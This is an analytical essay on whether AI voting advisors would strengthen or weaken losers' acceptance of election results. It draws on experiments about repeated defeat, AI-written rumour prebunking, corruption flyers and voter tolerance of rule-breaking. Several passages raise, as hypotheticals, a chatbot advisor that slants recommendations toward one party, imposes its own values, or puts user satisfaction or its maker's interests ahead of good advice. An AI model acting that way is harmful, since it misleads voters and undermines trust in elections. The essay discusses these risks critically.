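In *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, Kern, Marien and Muradova tested how repeated defeat affected 2,146 people in Ireland. Participants voted in three mock referendums, and after each one the researchers told them, at random, that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them. People who lost the first vote were less willing to accept the decision than people who won it, by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to accept the third decision fell with each earlier loss. But only people who lost all three votes were less satisfied with Irish democracy than people who had never lost, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. They also trusted political institutions less.

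These were also the only participants who never won, so an occasional win may be enough to protect trust. The votes were a few minutes apart and had no consequences, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of losing three national elections over a decade or more. It still suggests that an advisor whose slant kept one party out of office would damage trust more than one whose errors hurt different parties at different times.

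Voters can be disappointed by a loss and still accept the rules. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) compared winners and losers in 35 elections in 30 countries. Winners were more satisfied with democracy, and the gap was wider among people who strongly disliked the other side. But the two groups differed little on whether a majority should be able to override minority rights or whether a strong leader should bend the rules, even when they were highly polarized. The findings are reassuring, although people can endorse a principle in a survey without having to act on it.

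Supporters of a losing candidate can come to trust elections more after the defeat. In Zambia's 2021 election, President Edgar Lungu lost by 59% to 39% after a campaign in which the election commission had favored the government. Lungu called the election unfair. In *Where Are the Sore Losers?*, Kerr, Krönke and Wahman (2024) interviewed more than 1,300 voters before and after the election and found that trust in elections rose among supporters of both parties, though more among the winners. Lungu's supporters seem to have reasoned from the result itself that a commission biased in the president's favor would not have stolen the election from him. They didn't need technical knowledge of how officials count votes to reach this conclusion.

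Politicians may be harder to reassure than voters. Cruz and Dausgaard's *Elected Losers*, which used surveys of 8,141 Latin American legislators, found that those whose party lost power or seats trusted elections less, even in consolidated democracies. Their distrust matters because politicians decide whether to concede, and many supporters take their opinions from their party. An AI advisor that tells voters the count was fair may be competing with a party leader who disputes it.

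### Correcting rumors about the count

Two experiments tested whether AI-written information protects confidence in American elections. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, in which 4,293 registered voters read an article promoting one of five false rumors about elections, such as hacked voting machines. Beforehand, half read an AI-written article that warned them about the rumor and explained why it was wrong, while the others read about working from home.

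The warning lowered belief in the rumor by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and some of the effect remained a week later. Confidence in the national vote count fell in both groups after they read the false article, but it fell less with the warning (from 6.69 to 6.52) than without it (from 6.62 to 6.25). The warning left people 0.19 points more confident than the comparison group, but this difference was no longer significant after a week. Warnings that people had helped to write worked no better than those written by AI alone.

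In the second experiment, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) added a chatbot. They recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Most talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article with the same content. The rumors were about non-citizens voting and dead people on the voter rolls.

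| Effect on a scale from 0 to 10 | Right after | About a week after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumor discussed | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other rumor | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effect on the rumor that people had not discussed is encouraging, because no advisor can warn people about every false story in advance. Everyone had just read two articles promoting the assigned rumor, which may be why the effect on that rumor was smaller. The chatbot did not clearly outperform the article, but too few people read the article for a small difference to be detectable.

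The election result affected confidence in the count far more than the warnings did. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to other voters, roughly six times the immediate effect of the warnings. Because Trump won, the study can't show whether the warnings would have helped if he had lost. Republicans had begun with much less confidence than Democrats (5.8 against 8.4) and were more likely to believe the rumors in question. A test after a Republican defeat would provide much better evidence about whether losing voters accept the result.

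Both studies gave accurate information about elections that were generally well run. If an election is rigged, an honest advisor should lower people's trust in that election, which may lead to unrest. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of an advisor's success unless the elections are trustworthy.

### True information that discourages voters

Accurate bad news can also make people give up on politics. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in 2,360 voting precincts in 12 Mexican municipalities. A week before the 2009 local elections, the researchers delivered flyers to homes in randomly chosen precincts. Some flyers reported what share of a public works fund the mayor had spent corruptly, and others gave only neutral facts about spending.

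The corruption flyers lowered turnout by 2.5%. The mayor's party lost votes, as expected, but so did the challenging parties. People also became less likely to identify with the mayor's party. The effects were larger where the corruption was worse, and challenging parties lost more votes when their candidate was a state legislator, a job with a poor reputation. People seem to have concluded that the alternatives were no better. The flyers arrived after campaigning had legally ended, so challengers had no chance to explain what they would do differently.

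The same information could have had a better effect if it had come from an AI advisor that also told voters whether anyone on the ballot had a cleaner record. If nobody does, staying home is an understandable response. The information could strengthen or weaken losers' consent, because people with weaker party ties have less reason to follow a leader who refuses to concede, but also less reason to expect that waiting for the next election will help them.

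Reassuring voters about elections can also lower turnout. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey surveyed about 14,000 registered voters two weeks before the 2022 midterms. They explained to half of them that both parties oversee elections, so neither can change the result alone. The explanation raised the share with full trust in the results by about 5 percentage points, but it lowered turnout by 1.4 points, according to official records. The drop was almost entirely among Republicans, and it was largest among those who did not see the Democrats as a serious threat, whose turnout fell from 66% to 59%.

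Cao and Athey suspect that fear of the other side had motivated these people to vote, and that the message made them feel less needed. A drop of this size concentrated in one party could matter in a close race. An advisor that reassures voters about the count could avoid some of the drop by also telling them when the race is close.

### Whether voters punish rule-breakers

Losers have less reason to wait for the next election if the winners can change the rules to stay in power. Voters could prevent this by rejecting candidates who propose it. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik tested whether Americans would. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that support the other party (The Monkey Cage,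 *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care?*, 2018). From more than 21,000 choices, Graham and Svolik estimated that such positions led only about 3.5% of voters to abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred.

They also studied a real case, a 2017 special election in Montana in which the Republican candidate for Congress assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the news. Again, party loyalty mostly outweighed the offense.

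Participants in the candidate experiment knew about the undemocratic positions, so ignorance can't explain why they tolerated them. An AI advisor could still help people recognize a harmful proposal that looks technical, such as a change in who appoints election officials. But it could also make voters less willing to defend fair elections, by showing them how much they would lose on policy under the other party. The invented voter in the earlier example matched Party A better than Party B by 9 points. If Party A proposed to close polling stations in its opponents' areas, this voter would switch to Party B only if they valued fair elections more than that 9-point difference.

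Voters who value democracy may still support breaking its rules if they expect the other side to do so first and waiting seems too dangerous. Braley and colleagues (2023), who called this the subversion dilemma, found that partisans underestimated their opponents' commitment to democratic norms. When shown how committed the other side really was, partisans became more supportive of the norms themselves. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how AI could help citizens deliberate, regard this as a sign that the right information can reduce political mistrust, though Pentland also worked on the earlier study. A comparison of 25 short treatments by Voelkel et al. supports this view, since correcting such beliefs was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

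Telling people that the other party's voters respect democracy may be the most useful contribution an AI advisor could make to stability, because the correction is short, factual and relevant to both sides. But surveys measure what ordinary supporters think, and it is party leaders who decide whether to challenge a result. If a party's leaders plan to ignore a defeat, reassurance about its voters could make people less careful than they should be.

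### The case for apathy

Some political scientists have thought that democracies need inattentive citizens. Berelson, Lazarsfeld and McPhee argued in 1954 that people with little interest in politics make compromise easier, because they don't mind much when their side gives way. These people also change their votes more readily, which helps power to change hands. In 1975 Samuel Huntington blamed America's troubles partly on the surge of political participation in the 1960s, which had raised demands on the government while weakening its authority. He argued that democracy usually works best when some people stay uninvolved.

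If this is right, AI advisors could do harm by turning indifferent citizens into demanding ones. But Americans' political knowledge changed little between the 1940s and the 2020s, a period that included calm transfers of power and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Widespread ignorance was therefore not enough to keep losers peaceful. In Zambia, power changed hands peacefully in 2021 after an election with 70% turnout, the highest in any Zambian election since 2006. Kerr and colleagues think the turnout made the result more legitimate.

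The argument for apathy also conflates knowledge with passion. The two have usually gone together because people who cared about politics were the ones who learned about it. A chatbot could separate them by giving a mildly interested voter good information in five minutes, without years of partisan news. Voters who used the AI guide based on Ballotpedia reported less hostility to the other party, which suggests that people can learn about an election without becoming angrier.

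Berelson and his colleagues had a better case for the value of moderates. In Cao and Athey's experiment, greater trust reduced turnout mainly among less fearful Republicans. Their share of the Republican votes in the sample fell from about 33% to 29%, while more fearful Republicans voted as often as before. Indifferent people can soften political conflict only if some of them vote. An advisor that calmed moderates without giving them a reason to take part could leave the most hostile partisans to decide elections. That would be a reason to encourage moderates to vote, the opposite of what Huntington recommended.

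Huntington's view also has a moral problem, because the people who stay uninvolved are disproportionately poor and less educated. Stability that relies on their staying uninvolved may come at their expense. Huntington acknowledged that marginalizing some groups was undemocratic. By Przeworski's reasoning, this stability may not last either, since people who get nothing from elections have little reason to respect them.

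### Whether an advised vote is the voter's own

An election in which most people vote as a machine suggests could be a worse exercise in self-government, even if everyone accepts the results. Enríquez and colleagues hold that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them." They argue that citizens benefit from weighing reasons and listening to each other, and lose these benefits when they leave the thinking to software.

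This standard is demanding, because voters have always relied on others. A union member who follows the union's recommendation is still casting their own vote. Democracies also count votes regardless of the reasons behind them, even if the reason is a childhood loyalty or a candidate's pleasant smile. If those votes are legitimate, it is hard to see why a vote based on a chatbot's summary of party platforms would not be.

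A more reasonable test is whether the voter would stand by the choice after learning how the advisor arrived at it. Someone who states their priorities, sees how each party compares and picks the closest match would usually pass. So would someone who asks for a single name, if the recommendation reflects what they care about. A person whose advisor favored a party because that party's website was easier to read would probably feel misled. On this view, how long a voter deliberates matters less than whether the advice served the voter's aims.

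This test is harder to apply to an AI advisor than to a party or newspaper. Voters know which side a party is on and can often tell where a newspaper stands. A newspaper also publishes the same editorial for all its readers, so rivals can answer it, whereas a chatbot gives advice in private and may word it differently for each person. However, a chatbot can start from the voter's values, while a party wants the voter to adopt the party's.

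### Rule by experts in another form

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right not to be governed by incompetent decisions, and that giving more power to knowledgeable voters might protect that right. Under one of his proposals, everyone would vote and take a quiz, and the result would be an estimate of how the public would have voted if it were informed.

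David Estlund replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not give a person the right to rule. A doctor may be right about what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to control the patient's meals. Estlund also argued that any group selected for its knowledge might have biases that nobody can identify, so people could reasonably refuse to be ruled by it. This is a serious problem for knowledge quizzes, because scores correlate with income and race.

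AI advisors could achieve some of what Brennan wants without giving anyone extra votes. People who score badly on political quizzes would keep their full vote and get help using it, which weakens the case for taking power away from them. Estlund's objection also has less force against an advisor than against a ruler, since voters can ignore advice.

That freedom means less if nearly everyone uses the same advisor and rarely questions it. Each person would still have one vote, but the company that trained the advisor could have more influence over the result than any group of citizens. The company would not strictly be governing, and a persuasive newspaper with no competitors would raise the same concern. The risk depends on whether voters have other good advisors and whether enough voters use them.

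In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) considers a smaller version of this problem, in which AI advises members of a democratic assembly. He argues that chatbots have some advantages over human experts, such as being available at any time and having no careers to protect. The main danger, in his view, is that they impose their own values when they decide what to emphasize. He thinks debate and majority voting protect assemblies reasonably well, especially if several AI advisors argue against each other.

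Špecián's argument doesn't cover general elections, where the protection is weaker. Members of an assembly can compare answers and challenge a strange one before they vote. Most voters who consult a chatbot do so alone, and majority voting doesn't remove errors that many voters share. Having advisors argue with each other could still work for individual voters. For example, a chatbot could show how a competing system would answer the same question, although companies have little reason to advertise their rivals.

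### Private owners and suspicious losers

Most newspapers have private owners with political opinions, but a chatbot company can use a single update to change the political advice that millions of people receive, and outsiders may not notice. Enríquez and colleagues also worry that commercial incentives will lead companies to put users' satisfaction ahead of good advice.

Companies that make AI advisors have a conflict of interest when candidates disagree about how to regulate AI. If a voter asks an advisor which candidate has the better technology policy, the advisor's maker could gain or lose a great deal from the answer. The company may be fair, but the voter has no easy way to know. Newspaper owners face similar conflicts, for example over tax policy, but readers can at least see what the newspaper printed.

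Losers may seize on these conflicts. Altman (2026) warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that people may doubt the outcome of even a fair vote if the winning side used AI persuasion that nobody can inspect. Altman focuses mainly on referendum campaigns and illustrates the danger with a hypothetical scenario set in 2029, so the warning is a prediction with little evidence so far. The warning applies at least as well to AI advisors that voters think are neutral.

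A defeated party that blamed biased AI advice could cite real evidence, because researchers have already measured slants in chatbots' recommendations in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. At current levels of use, such a slant would probably move the margin by a fraction of a percentage point, but in a very close race nobody could prove that it made no difference. A recount would not settle the dispute, because officials can't review millions of private conversations. Even if they could, they would not know how each person would have voted without the advice.

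Such complaints have a receptive audience. In Verasight's poll of March 2026, 63% of American adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, including 38% who were not at all comfortable. Only 11% were very comfortable. People aged 30 to 49 were much more open to it than those 65 and over (48% compared with 22%).

The parties hardly differed, with 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats uncomfortable. This is encouraging for losers' consent, because distrust of AI advice is not yet a partisan cause, though it could become one if a party blamed chatbots for a narrow defeat. The question was about people's own choices, and someone who would never use a chatbot this way might be even less happy to lose because other people did.

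Campaigns face a similar reaction when they use AI to contact voters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned conversation about an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether a person or a chatbot would conduct it and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinion, and they trusted the organization behind it less. They also preferred conversations meant to inform over those meant to persuade. An AI advisor has an advantage because the voter starts the conversation, but it would lose much of that advantage if people came to think it was trying to persuade them.

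Altman proposes public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of private ones. A public advisor would remove commercial incentives, but it could make losers more suspicious if the government controlled it. In Zambia, for example, the president appointed the head of the election commission, and the commission favored the government during the campaign. A public advisor would need an independent board that every major party had agreed to before the election.

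Audits are easier to arrange and would help most if done early. An auditor who publishes a chatbot's recommendations a month before the vote gives every party time to object and the company time to fix mistakes. If the results look fair, a party that accepted the method beforehand will find it harder to blame the chatbot for a loss. If they look unfair, voters will know before they vote, which is much better than hearing it from the losing party afterwards.
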